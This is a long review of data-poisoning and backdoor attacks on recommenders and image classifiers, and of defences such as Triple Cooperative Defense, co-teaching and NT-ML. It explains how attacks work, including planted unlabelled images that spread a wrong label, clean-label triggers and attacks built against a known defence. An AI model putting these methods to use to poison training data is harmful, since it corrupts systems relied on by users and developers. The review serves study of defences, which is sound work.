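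*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become fewer, and that the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels affects how strong it becomes. Grouping similar images to make better initial pseudo-labels improved the final model. This is relevant to the short pre-training in Triple Cooperative Defense.

Recorded ratings are also a small share of the defence's training data. If half the empty cells receive labels, recorded ratings make up about 12% of the entries for MovieLens-100K and 4% for FilmTrust. Arazo and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 with 8% to 16% true labels in each batch, and they remedied a low share by repeating those labels. Under a poisoning attack, repeating the recorded ratings would also repeat the fake ones.

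### Why a second model helps, and for how long

A second model with different initial weights or training examples may label the fox correctly. An agreement rule would then leave the photograph unlabelled. In co-training, the second model can still receive the wrong label from the first, but it has no prior tendency to make that mistake, and labels on other examples may outweigh the wrong one.

This protection lasts only while the models differ, and exchanging labels makes them more alike, as Wang and Zhou's theorem on shrinking disagreement predicts. Chen and colleagues saw this happen in tri-net, so they retrained the three modules every few rounds on the original labelled images, with different noise in the labels for each module. Leaving out this step made the results worse on all three datasets.

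In *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition*, Qiao, Shen and colleagues (2018) tried to keep two networks different by using adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Each network learns to classify correctly the images that fool the other, so the two don't share the same weaknesses. Their error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was 9.03%.

A year later, the single network of Arazo and colleagues reached 5.97% error on that benchmark, better than both Deep Co-Training and tri-net. The comparison isn't exact, since the systems differ in more than the number of networks, but it shows that using several models is not the only defence against confirmation bias and may not be the best.

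Making the models too different can also reduce accuracy. Kesgin and Amasyali gave the three models in tri-training separate thirds of the labelled texts. On news topics, with 10% of the texts labelled, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 83.2%, below the 90.5% reached with labelled data alone. Each model had too little data to produce good pseudo-labels. Tri-training with disagreement lost little accuracy from the split and still reached 93.2%.

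The same study also tested a remedy that uses only one model. Self-training did not help on news topics when the network continued from its previous state in every round. When Kesgin and Amasyali instead started each round with a new, randomly initialised network, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.0%, the best result of any method at that share of labels. A likely reason is that a new network has not yet fitted the old mistakes, although it still trains on the pseudo-labels that contain them.

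### Train where models differ, or where they agree?

Research on noisy labels studies a problem closer to poisoning, in which every example has a label, but some labels are wrong and nobody knows which. Researchers in this field have drawn opposite conclusions about agreement.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, train two classifiers and update them only on examples where their predictions differ. Training therefore slows as the classifiers improve, before they start to fit the wrong labels. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the procedure converges quickly, but they also construct a case where a perfect classifier exists and two randomly initialised linear classifiers very probably end with an error of at least 1/8, however long they train. The rule cannot correct an example that both classifiers get wrong in the same way, because they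 agree on it.

Co-teaching, from 2018, selects examples by their loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits the recorded label. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a low loss early in training suggests a correct label. Two networks process the same batch, and each passes the examples on which its own loss is lowest to the other for training. If an estimated 20% of the labels are wrong, each network passes on about 80% of the batch. The exchange matters because the two networks make different selection mistakes at first. The version of MentorNet used for comparison here applies the same idea with one network, which trains on the examples it selects.

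Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) showed in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that the two networks in Co-teaching gradually become alike, after which the method works like MentorNet. Their method, Co-teaching+, discards every example on which the networks agree, then has the networks exchange low-loss examples from those that remain. The table shows accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 training images in 200 classes) after the researchers deliberately changed some of the labels.

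| Method | 20% changed at random | 50% changed at random | 45% changed to one similar class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all labels | 35.56% | 19.58% | 26.14% |
| Decoupling | 36.28% | 22.61% | 26.10% |
| MentorNet | 45.49% | 35.47% | 26.22% |
| Co-teaching | 45.60% | 37.09% | 27.41% |
| Co-teaching+ | 47.73% | 41.19% | 26.54% |

Selecting low-loss examples gave by far the largest gain when labels were changed at random. Adding a second network, as in Co-teaching, gave only 0.1 to 1.6 points more, and keeping the two networks different added another 2 to 4. Decoupling did little by itself, so disagreement seems to help mainly when added to a method that already removes wrong labels.

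The last column matters most for poisoning. In it, 45% of the images in a class carried the label of one other class, as if labellers kept confusing two breeds of dog. No method gained more than 1.3 points over a network that used every label. When the wrong labels in a class all name the same other class, they form a pattern that both networks learn, so these labels have a low loss in both. A push attack has this structure too. On smaller datasets, Yu and colleagues found that Co-teaching+ beat Co-teaching on this kind of label error, so the result depends on the task. They assumed in these tests that the share of wrong labels was known.

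JoCoR, which Wei, Feng and colleagues introduced in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement* (2020), takes the opposite approach. It trains two networks together on one loss, which penalises them for missing the recorded label and for predicting different probabilities from each other. It updates them using only the examples with the lowest loss. The reasoning is that two networks will often agree on a correctly labelled example and seldom on a wrongly labelled one.

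Two images labelled "cat" in a two-class task show the conflict. Both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.6 for the first image. For the second, one network gives 0.9 and the other 0.4.

| | Both networks at 0.6 | One at 0.9, one at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined loss against the label | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| JoCoR's penalty for differing | 0 | 1.30 |
| JoCoR | prefers this image | tends to drop this image |
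| Co-teaching+ | drops this image | considers this image |

Wei and colleagues reported better results than Co-teaching+ in most of their tests, which does not support the claim that networks must be kept from converging. The two approaches differ partly because agreement helps indicate whether a label is right, while disagreement helps indicate whether a model can still learn from it. Tri-training with disagreement uses both signals, with mixed results. It did best with scarce labels in the Turkish tests and in word tagging, but did worse than ordinary tri-training on the Amazon reviews.

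### Accidental clicks in recommenders

Recommenders that use implicit feedback learn from noisy labels, because people click by accident and buy things they turn out to dislike. In *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement* (2022), Wang, Xin and colleagues observed that different recommendation models make similar predictions for interactions that reflect real taste, while their predictions for noisy ones vary more. They therefore trained two models together and penalised differences between the models' estimates of what users really like. They found that this improved recommendations on several datasets and with several types of model.

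This is the closest support, outside tests with an attacker, for the reasoning behind Triple Cooperative Defense. However, it relies on people's mistaken clicks being unrelated to one another, so that each model fits them differently or not at all. Coordinated fake ratings don't meet this condition because they are related by design.

### Language models that learn from their own majority answers

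Language models can now train on agreement among their own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer each unlabelled question many times, takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the answers that match it. On one set of competition mathematics problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of a model with seven billion parameters. The votes all come from one model, so the method is a form of self-training, and it works when the right answer is the most common one. This can happen even if the model is usually wrong, because wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to be scattered over many values. If there are only two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority of 65 independent answers is right about 95% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the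 majority is right about 5% of the time, so training usually rewards the wrong answer and makes it more frequent. Drawing more answers makes this worse, because the majority then matches the model's more likely answer more reliably.

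## Tests of the defence on poisoned movie ratings

Fake profiles can mislead three recommenders the way a wrong majority misleads a language model. Wang, Lian and colleagues tested Triple Cooperative Defense against this problem and found that it removed most of the damage from five existing attacks. In the extended version, Wang, Wu and colleagues added stronger attacks, and two of these attacks got past the defence on the largest dataset.

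### Five items to promote

The tests use the FilmTrust, MovieLens-100K and MovieLens-1M datasets. At the 3% attack size from the earlier examples, the attacker adds about 24, 28 and 181 fake accounts, respectively. The attacker knows 40% of the data and trains a copy of the recommender on it to plan fake ratings that promote five target items. The targets are random items in one set of tests and unpopular items with fewer than five ratings in another.

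The 2022 tests include five attacks. Random and Average add ordinary-looking ratings to the fake profiles, and AUSH imitates real accounts. PGA and TNA choose the ratings by optimisation, with TNA focusing on a small group of influential users.

Wang, Lian and colleagues compare their defence with adversarial training and with a defence that shifts the user and item vectors at random. They limit the shifts to 0.03 as a compromise between protection and accuracy.

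The main measure is HR@50, the share of cases in which a given item appears in a user's top 50 recommendations. Reaching the top 50 matters even though few services show 50 suggestions at once, because many use collaborative filtering to pick candidates for another model to rank. All results are averages over 30 runs.

### How much damage the defence removes

To compare attacks of different strength, the researchers calculate a robustness improvement:

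RI = 1 − (HR defended − HR clean) / (HR attacked − HR clean)

"Clean" is an undefended recommender trained without fake profiles, and "attacked" is the same recommender trained with them. A value of 1 means the defence returns the target's exposure to the clean level, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it makes matters worse.

On clean MovieLens-100K data, HR@50 for random target items is 0.0244, so an average target reaches about 23 of the 943 users. The TNA attack raises HR@50 to 0.2355, or 222 users, and the defence lowers it to 0.0334, or 31 users. The defence therefore removes about 96% of the increase, a robustness improvement of 1 − 0.0090/0.2111 ≈ 0.96. The table shows HR@50 for the same attack on all three datasets.

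| Dataset and targets | Clean | Attacked | Adversarial training | Random shifts | Triple Cooperative Defense | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, random | 0.1628 | 0.5463 | 0.5346 | 0.5489 | 0.4086 | 36% |
| FilmTrust, unpopular | 0.0000 | 0.4276 | 0.4251 | 0.4444 | 0.0416 | 90% |
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.0244 | 0.2355 | 0.2411 | 0.2369 | 0.0334 | 96% |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0.0000 | 0.3011 | 0.3624 | 0.2986 | 0.0015 | over 99% |
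| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.0000 | 0.2622 | 0.1663 | 0.2403 | 0.0042 | 98% |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0.0000 | 0.8654 | 0.8525 | 0.8650 | 0.0269 | 97% |

The other two defences did very little, except that adversarial training removed 37% of the damage for random items on MovieLens-1M. In other tests, it changed almost nothing or left the targets slightly more vulnerable.

On the two MovieLens datasets, Triple Cooperative Defense worked about equally well whether the attacker knew 20% of the data or all of it. Knowing more data didn't reliably strengthen attacks on undefended systems. On FilmTrust, for example, TNA pushed random targets to 0.5619 with 20% of the data but only to 0.3380 with all of it.

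On MovieLens-1M, Wang, Lian and colleagues varied the share of agreed pseudo-labels that the models trained on. Protection improved as the share rose, and the 20% used in their main tests was already enough for a large improvement against the attacks they tested.

### Better recommendations for real users

A defence should hide the target item without making users' other recommendations much worse. To measure recommendation quality, the researchers held out one item that each user had liked and counted how often it appeared in that user's top 50, so a higher number is better. The figures come from the tests with TNA and random targets.

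| Training | FilmTrust | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no defence | 0.8264 | 0.1995 | 0.0827 |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 0.8079 | 0.1990 | 0.0748 |
| Poisoned data, adversarial training | 0.7840 | 0.1933 | 0.0540 |
| Poisoned data, random shifts | 0.8021 | 0.1967 | 0.0713 |
| Poisoned data, Triple Cooperative Defense | 0.8639 | 0.2897 | 0.1101 |

Even when trained on poisoned data, the defended models did better than an undefended model trained on clean data, by 45% on MovieLens-100K and 33% on MovieLens-1M. Pseudo-labels usually bring much smaller gains when the starting model is already good, which suggests that the starting model was weak at this task.

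A plausible reason is that the undefended recommender learns only from recorded ratings, so its training doesn't teach it how to score films a user hasn't rated, and a top-50 list consists entirely of such films. A film with only three ratings, all high, can get a very high predicted score for nearly everybody. If the pseudo-labels pull such films back towards a typical score, they would improve the lists as well as weaken a push attack. Neither version of the work reports results for the defence on clean data, which would show how much of the change is unrelated to attacks.

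### FilmTrust and the choice of films

In the first table, the defence did worst on random items in FilmTrust, where it removed only 36% of the damage from TNA. In the extended version, Wang, Wu and colleagues got almost the same result, with 0.2065 on clean data, 0.6826 under attack and 0.5125 with the defence. They suspect FilmTrust is too small to represent real users well.

In some other FilmTrust cases, the defence looks weak only because the attack did little or no damage. For unpopular items, the Average attack reached an HR@50 of only 0.0020 in the extended tests, equivalent to fewer than two of the 796 users, and the defence cut this to 0.0008. For random items, the Average and Random attacks lowered the targets' HR@50 instead of raising it. In the 2022 tests, Average lowered it from 0.1617 to 0.1005, so the robustness formula divides by a negative number and its result has no useful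 meaning.

Judging by the clean results, the researchers probably used the same five target films in all 30 runs. Every user's list has 50 places, so on average a film appears in about 50/2,011, or 2.5%, of the FilmTrust lists. The equivalent figures are 3.0% for MovieLens-100K and 1.3% for MovieLens-1M. If the researchers had drawn five new random targets for each run, the clean HR@50 should have been close to these values, but it was about 0.16 on FilmTrust and exactly 0.0000 on MovieLens-1M. The FilmTrust five probably included a film that most users would have been shown anyway. If the targets were fixed, the 30 runs average out the randomness of training but not the choice of films, and each "random items" result describes five particular films.

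### Attacks built with co-training

Wang, Wu and colleagues then built two new attacks. They argue that existing attacks are weaker than they could be because attackers plan them against a recommender with no defence. Their first attack, CoAttack, optimises all the fake profiles together while training a copy of the undefended recommender. The second, GCoAttack, does the same with a copy that uses Triple Cooperative Defense, which makes it an adaptive attack, meaning one optimised against the defence in use.

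Even without a defence, GCoAttack was usually the stronger of the two attacks. On random items in MovieLens-100K, its HR@50 was 0.5008, against 0.3952 for the best of the older attacks. The table gives HR@50 for both attacks, with and without the defence.

| Dataset and targets | Clean | CoAttack, no defence | CoAttack, defended | GCoAttack, no defence | GCoAttack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
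| FilmTrust, random | 0.2065 | 0.6443 | 0.1693 | 0.8578 | 0.1721 |
| FilmTrust, unpopular | 0.0000 | 0.4429 | 0.0122 | 0.7263 | 0.0362 |
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.0535 | 0.4280 | 0.0981 | 0.5008 | 0.1026 |
| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0.0000 | 0.9876 | 0.0012 | 0.9874 | 0.0069 |
| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.0000 | 0.2261 | 0.3588 | 0.2662 | 0.3662 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0.0000 | 0.9898 | 0.8046 | 0.9978 | 0.8644 |

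The defence worked on the two smaller datasets. On MovieLens-100K, it cut GCoAttack's result for random items from 0.5008 to 0.1026, removing 89% of the damage. GCoAttack was designed to get around the defence, so its failure is stronger evidence than the failure of attacks that ignore the defence. However, it is only one adaptive attack, designed by the same group as the defence, so a better one might still succeed.

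The defence failed on MovieLens-1M. Under GCoAttack, the average unpopular target still reached 86% of users, about 5,200 of 6,040. For random items, exposure was higher with the defence (0.3662) than without it (0.2662). Adversarial training, which was ineffective elsewhere, did better here, at 0.1841. The published table nevertheless marks the defence's results for both attacks as statistically significant improvements over the best rival.

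Adapting to the defence doesn't explain most of this harm. CoAttack uses no knowledge of the defence and did nearly as much, reaching 0.8046 on unpopular items and 0.3588 on random ones. GCoAttack did more harm than CoAttack against the defence in all six rows, but by six percentage points at most. DL, an older optimisation attack that gave Wang, Wu and colleagues the idea for CoAttack, also did more harm against the defence than the 2022 attacks, though its 0.1444 on unpopular items was far below CoAttack's result.

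One possible cause is that the models used only 20% of the agreed pseudo-labels on MovieLens-1M, but all of them on the other datasets. If two models agree on half of the empty cells, a rare film in MovieLens-1M gets about 600 pseudo-labels alongside 181 fake ratings, so about 23% of its ratings are fake, compared with about 6% on MovieLens-100K. Wang, Wu and colleagues write that using 20% to 30% of the agreed labels already gives satisfactory protection on MovieLens-1M, which doesn't fit their results for the two new attacks.

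Pre-training may also contribute. The models make about five times as many updates on MovieLens-1M as on MovieLens-100K before they start labelling, so they may already agree on a high score for the target. Neither factor can fully explain the failure, because the defence stopped the five older attacks with the same settings. Repeating the MovieLens-1M tests with all the labels, and then with shorter pre-training, would show how much each factor contributes, but the published tests of the new attacks use only one setting.

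### Errors in the published tables

In the extended version's comparison of defences on MovieLens-1M, the researchers probably copied six of the eight undefended results for random items from the wrong column of another table. That table lists the same attacks at different levels of attacker knowledge. For GCoAttack, it has 0.3002 when the attacker knows the standard 40% of the data and 0.2662 at 20%, but the comparison uses 0.2662. The AUSH, PGA, TNA, DL and CoAttack entries also match the 20% figures.

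With 0.3002 as the baseline, the defence still made both attacks more damaging, but by less. The increase was 22% instead of 38% for GCoAttack, and 45% instead of 59% for CoAttack.

The FilmTrust results contain a different error. The undefended figures for random items appear to be shifted by one column, so the table gives TNA as 0.1250 when its real value is 0.6826. This makes the defence seem to have quadrupled the attack's success, when it actually reduced it. The 2022 paper's table of attacker knowledge repeats five MovieLens-100K figures, digit for digit, as results for MovieLens-1M.

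The text of the extended version also makes the defence look better than its tables do. It reports that the defence reduces the impact of attacks by over 88% on random items and over 82% on unpopular ones. The 2022 paper gives the same averages in nearly the same words, although the extended version covers three more attacks. Averages recalculated from the new tables are about 80% for random items and 84% for unpopular ones, with the copying errors corrected and cases in which an attack lowered exposure left out. Averages can easily be this high when most attacks fail almost completely, and they don't show that two attacks succeeded on the largest dataset. The text doesn't mention those two attacks' success either.

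### Agreement, or simply more ratings?

Both versions show that the complete defence works against many attacks, but not that it works because of agreement between models. The tests don't compare agreed labels with labels from a single model or labels that involve no prediction.

A rough calculation suggests that giving every unlabelled user the same score, with no models or agreement, would probably keep the attacked film out of most people's top 50. The film in the earlier example has honest ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5 and 28 fake ratings of 5, which average 4.75. If 470 other users, half of those who haven't rated it, are given a label of 3.5, the film's average drops to 3.58. The label is close to the average score in MovieLens-100K. With 181 fake ratings and 604 labels, as on MovieLens-1M, the film's average is 3.84, so this method would protect less well on the dataset where the real defence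 also did worse.

Agreement may still be useful, because a constant label of 3.5 contains no information about individual tastes and might not improve the recommendations for real users by 45%. But both explanations are consistent with more labels giving more protection, and with the better accuracy on held-out items. To separate them, one would train recommenders on equal numbers of labels from three sources: agreed predictions, one model's predictions and a constant. Counting how often two models agree on a wrong high score for the target would also help.

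The choice of rival defences is also a weakness. Both rivals shift the model's vectors, which the researchers themselves consider weak protection against fake profiles. Their doubt comes from a 2021 paper that three of the 2022 paper's four researchers co-wrote. It proposed adversarial poisoning training, which adds extra profiles to the training data. Wang, Lian and colleagues took their robustness formula from that paper but did not include its defence in the comparison. Nor did they include detectors that delete suspicious accounts, even though avoiding deletion is one of the main advantages they claim for their method.

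All the tests use matrix factorisation on explicit ratings, which may be an unusually easy system to attack. Without a defence, unpopular targets in the tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues reached the top 50 for up to 99.8% of users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, a 2026 study of attacks, used the same MovieLens-1M data but tested recommenders that learn from implicit feedback instead of scores. Even under the strongest attacks, unpopular targets in that study reached the top 20 for fewer than 1% of users.

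The 2026 attacks used 1% fake accounts instead of 3%, a shorter list and a looser definition of "unpopular". Even with these differences, the gap is very large. One likely reason is that the implicit-feedback models already train on the empty cells, treating them as weak evidence that a user isn't interested. If so, much of what Triple Cooperative Defense fixes may be a problem of recommenders that ignore empty cells, and it could help other kinds of recommender far less.

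### Defences since 2022

Most later work on defending recommenders has taken other approaches. The 2023 survey *Robust Recommender System* groups defences against malicious attacks into fraudster detection, adversarial training and certifiable robust training, which aims to guarantee a limit on what an attacker can achieve. Triple Cooperative Defense doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, and it comes with no guarantee.

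Zhang and colleagues, who improved adversarial training with user-specific shifts, also studied how an attack's effect on users changes during training. They trained recommenders for 300 epochs on Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at places, and recorded every 30 epochs which users had a target item in their top 50. Almost no user was affected at all ten checks, and most of those affected at some point changed status several times. The tests of Triple Cooperative Defense evaluated only one model per run, the one with the smallest squared error, so they don't show whether protection holds steady during training.

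Self-Purification Data Sanitization is the closest recent relative of Triple Cooperative Defense, and Zhang and colleagues' method became its main rival. Long, Chen and Chen describe it in *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization* (2026). It uses a single model to correct that model's own training data. After each epoch, it replaces the recorded interactions of the 1% of users it rates most vulnerable with the items the model most confidently predicts for them. It also applies per-user shifts to the vectors. The method deletes data as well as adding labels, and no second model checks the labels.

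With both parts together, the method cut the targets' HR@50 to 0.006% under one attack on a matrix factorisation model trained on Gowalla, compared with 0.028% for Zhang and colleagues' method. On LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the network linking users and items, it cut the figure from 0.456% to 0.026% under another attack. On average, it reduced the success of attacks by 64% relative to Zhang and colleagues' method. Real users still got better recommendations than from an undefended model. The improvements are on very small numbers, however, since 0.028% is 28 users in 100,000.

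When Long and colleagues used label replacement without the shifts, the targets' HR@50 rose to 1.643% under the Random attack, the simplest in the set. The undefended model had reached only 0.246% under Rev, the attack to which it was most vulnerable. They conclude that updating labels blindly amplifies the attack. A likely mechanism is confirmation bias, because the replacement labels are the items the model already ranks highest for a vulnerable user, and these will include a promoted item if the attack has begun to work.

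This is the best available evidence on how labels from one model behave under attack, and it supports the idea that such labels need an outside check, but it doesn't test the agreement rule. Long and colleagues replaced data for a few vulnerable users, whereas Triple Cooperative Defense adds labels for all users and includes low scores as well as high ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a second and third model would have caught the bad labels or produced the same ones. Long and colleagues also tested only four existing attacks, none of them optimised against their method, so their defence hasn't had the kind of test that Triple Cooperative Defense had with GCoAttack.

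They varied the size of the attack from 1% to 3% fake accounts, whereas neither version of the Triple Cooperative Defense work tests its defence at different attack sizes. As the number of fake accounts rose, the protection from Zhang and colleagues' method weakened noticeably, and that from the new method weakened much less.

Attacks have improved too. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* aims to create fake profiles that also work on recommenders different from the copy the attacker trained. It tested the attacks on MovieLens-1M against three defences: a detector that removes fake users, adversarial poisoning training, and PamaCF, a 2024 method that adjusts the shifts for each user. The table shows how often targets reached the top 10 when the paper used its method to strengthen an existing attack, RevAdv.

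| Attack and recommender | No defence | Detector | Adversarial poisoning training | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv on LightGCN | 0.0186 | 0.0184 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| Strengthened RevAdv on LightGCN | 0.0259 | 0.0241 | 0.0253 | 0.0216 |
| RevAdv on BPR | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.0113 | 0.0119 |
| Strengthened RevAdv on BPR | 0.0181 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 |

BPR is a recommender that learns to rank the items a user chose above those the user didn't. Every defence lowered the hit rate, but none by more than a fifth. The strengthened attack did better against the best defence than the original did against no defence. These are raw hit rates, which include any exposure the targets would have had without an attack. They therefore understate how much of the damage each defence removed, and they can't be compared directly with the 96% from the 2022 tests.

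Even this much evidence is missing for attacks that need very few fake accounts. *IndirectAD* describes one such attack for promoting items and leaves open whether robust training can stop it.

Neither *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* nor the work of Long and colleagues includes Triple Cooperative Defense in its comparisons. All published tests of the defence appear to come from the group that designed it and to use the same three film datasets and type of recommender. The group has released its code, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons, starting with labels from a single model and with MovieLens-1M at the full share of pseudo-labels.

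## Attacks on pseudo-labels, and defences whose models train on separate data

The recommender tests don't show whether labels from several models resist poisoning better than labels from one. Most of the other evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have attacked the labelling step directly and built defences in which each model trains on its own share of the data.

### Planted images that need no label

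Developers often collect unlabelled images from the public web, where anyone can post. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) tests attacks by someone who can add images to such a collection but can't label them. The attacker picks one image and a wrong class for it, and the attack succeeds if the trained model puts that image in that class.

The planted images form a series of small steps from a correctly labelled image of the chosen class to the attacker's image. The model assigns that class to the planted image closest to the labelled one, trains on this pseudo-label, and then labels the next image in the same way, until it assigns the class to the attacker's image. The attack succeeded in 67% of trials when planted images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, about 50 images on CIFAR-10, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. The poisoned models classified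 other images as accurately as clean models did, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

Carlini did not test whether a second or third model would have helped, but his results allow an estimate. He attacked three leading methods (MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch) that train a model on labels it has guessed. In each set of eight trials, he used the same pairs of images for all three methods. The table shows how many of the eight CIFAR-10 trials ended in a successful attack when the model had 40 labelled images.

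| Training method | 0.1% planted | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| UDA | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| At least two of the three | 5 or more | 7 or more | 8 |

The last row follows from the others. At 0.1%, the attack succeeded 17 times in total. If it had worked on two or more methods in only four trials, it could have succeeded at most 4 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 16 times, so it must have worked on two or more in at least five trials. So in most trials, at least two of the three models would have agreed on the attacker's class, even though they were trained by different methods.

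One weakness of this estimate is that the three models trained separately. An agreement rule applied throughout training might slow the spread, because two models would have to accept each planted image before a third learned from it. However, the result seems to depend heavily on the images. Carlini trained 1,600 more models, one for every combination of 40 labelled images and 40 images to attack. Attacks on some images succeeded from almost any labelled image, while attacks on others hardly ever did, for reasons he could not explain. A second model of the same kind would probably fail on many of the same images.

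The more accurate training methods were also easier to attack. With 250 labelled images and 0.2% of the unlabelled data planted by the attacker, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on the three leading methods. It rarely succeeded on four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Carlini suspects this is because better methods extract more from the unlabelled data. Adding correctly labelled images helped some methods more than others. With 0.1% planted, increasing the labelled images from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's successes on MixMatch from five trials in eight to one, but on FixMatch it still succeeded in seven of eight.

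An attacker who knew none of the labelled images did worse. With 1% planted, about half of the attacks produced the chosen class. In the rest, the model still mislabelled the image, but the wrong class seems to have depended partly on which planted image the model first labelled with confidence. Two models could easily give the image different wrong classes, so an agreement rule might block the label.

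Carlini's defence uses the training history of one model. The model's predictions for planted images change together from epoch to epoch, while its prediction for an ordinary image is influenced by many others at once. When the attack had succeeded, this difference separated planted images from ordinary ones perfectly in every task he tried. The defender then removes the planted images and trains again, which doubles the training time. Carlini expects future attacks to get around this defence.

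### Triggers in correctly labelled images

A backdoor attack hides a trigger, such as a faint pattern, in some training images. The trained model behaves normally except on images with the trigger, which it puts in a class the attacker chose. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) report in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* that attackers can control up to 90% of a semi-supervised model's outputs this way by altering a tiny part of the unlabelled data.

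In the attacks that work best, the altered images already belong to the attacker's target class. Suppose that class is "bird". The attacker adds the trigger to unlabelled photographs of birds, the model correctly labels them as birds, and training on them links the trigger with the label. The trigger is a simpler clue than feathers or a beak, so the model comes to rely on it and later classifies a horse with the trigger as a bird.

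An agreement rule gives no protection here because it tests whether labels are correct, and these are. Three accurate models would all label the altered photographs as birds, and the third would learn the link from the labels the other two agreed on. A confidence threshold fails for the same reason. According to *C-Score* (2026), confidence may also stop indicating good pseudo-labels once the unlabelled data come from a different distribution than the labelled data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022), two simple attacks that influence pseudo-labels were consistently effective when the trigger survived the random image changes used in training.

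The defence by Wang, Geng and colleagues is therefore meant to weaken the link between trigger and class without adding labellers. It blurs the images, which removes much of the trigger pattern. Early in training, the model learns which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to, because a trigger that rules out nine classes is harder to learn than one that points to a single class. Later, the defence blends unlabelled images with labelled ones from other classes, so that the trigger appears with many labels. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 84.7% to 1.8%. The first two steps alone had almost the same effect but reduced accuracy on clean images, which the blending restored.

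### Two networks that teach each other

Some defences do use a second network. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, consider a developer who trains on labelled images from an untrusted source and also has a small set of trusted images. They noticed that when a poisoned network mistakes a dog with a trigger for a truck, "dog" is often its second choice. Their defence uses this in three steps:

1. A first network trains normally on the poisoned data.
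2. A second network trains on the first one's class probabilities, leaving out the class that the recorded label names. If the first network gives a triggered dog 0.97 for "truck", 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for everything else, the second learns from a "dog" probability of 0.67.
3. Both networks continue training on the trusted images. The second imitates the first one's class probabilities, and the first imitates the second one's internal activations.

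The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images classified as the attacker's class, with trusted images equal to 5% of the training set. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but keeps their correct labels. The fourth column gives the results for one poisoned network that continued training on the trusted images.

| Attack | Type | No defence | One network, trusted images | NT-ML |
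|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | changed labels | 97.9% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| WaNet | changed labels | 92.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| BPP | changed labels | 99.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| LC | clean-label | 100.0% | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| Refool | clean-label | 90.7% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Narcissus | clean-label | 86.5% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Average | | 94.4% | 13.2% | 3.3% |

Most of the protection came from the trusted images, which stopped four of the six attacks without a second network. The second network made a large difference only against LC. Mutual teaching also preserved more accuracy on clean images, which was 91.1% without a defence, 84.4% with one network and 88.0% with NT-ML. Before any trusted images were used, the second network alone still assigned 78% of triggered images to the attacker's class. This is weak support for a scheme such as Triple Cooperative Defense, in which the models have no trusted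 data.

Huo and Wolter also tried teaching in one direction only. When the first network taught the second, the second became accurate but kept the backdoor. When the second taught the first, accuracy and attack success were both low. Each student took on both the strengths and the faults of its teacher, and the same could happen when two poisoned recommenders label data for a third.

On all three image datasets, the attack that succeeded most often against the defence was a clean-label one, with a success rate of 9% to 10%. The defended network can misclassify an image even when the attack fails. Under Refool, which adds a reflection to the picture, it classified only 44% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

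*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) describes a defence that uses two networks and needs no trusted images. One network is allowed to learn the backdoor and serves as a detector, because the certainty of its predictions differs between poisoned and clean examples. The other trains on the examples that the detector classifies as credible. The method prevented backdoors from six attacks on two datasets. Because the networks have different jobs, the method does not depend on two similar models making different mistakes.

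Results like these should be treated with caution. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Most tested only attacks that change labels, over 73% used MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and almost none tested an attacker who knew the defence. When the reviewers re-tested selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially. Unlike most defences, NT-ML was tested against three clean-label attacks, but its designers left attackers who know the method to future work. The recommender defence has been tested against one attack by an attacker who knew the defence.

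### A checker that has not learned the poison

Two models that learn from the same false labels both fit the errors that each is supposed to catch in the other. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured how much this matters, using an attack that changes 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels and no images. A network trained on those labels classifies 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the attacker's class.

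Their check compares each image with its nearest neighbours and counts how many carry a different label. Which images count as neighbours depends on the features, the numbers with which a network describes an image. The researchers kept the check and the labels fixed and changed only the features. They scored the check by the chance that a false label looks more suspicious than an honest one, for an attack that turns dogs into cats:

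| Features from | Score |
|---|---|
| A network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| A public network that never saw any of the labels | 0.967 |
| A network trained on the true labels | 0.995 |

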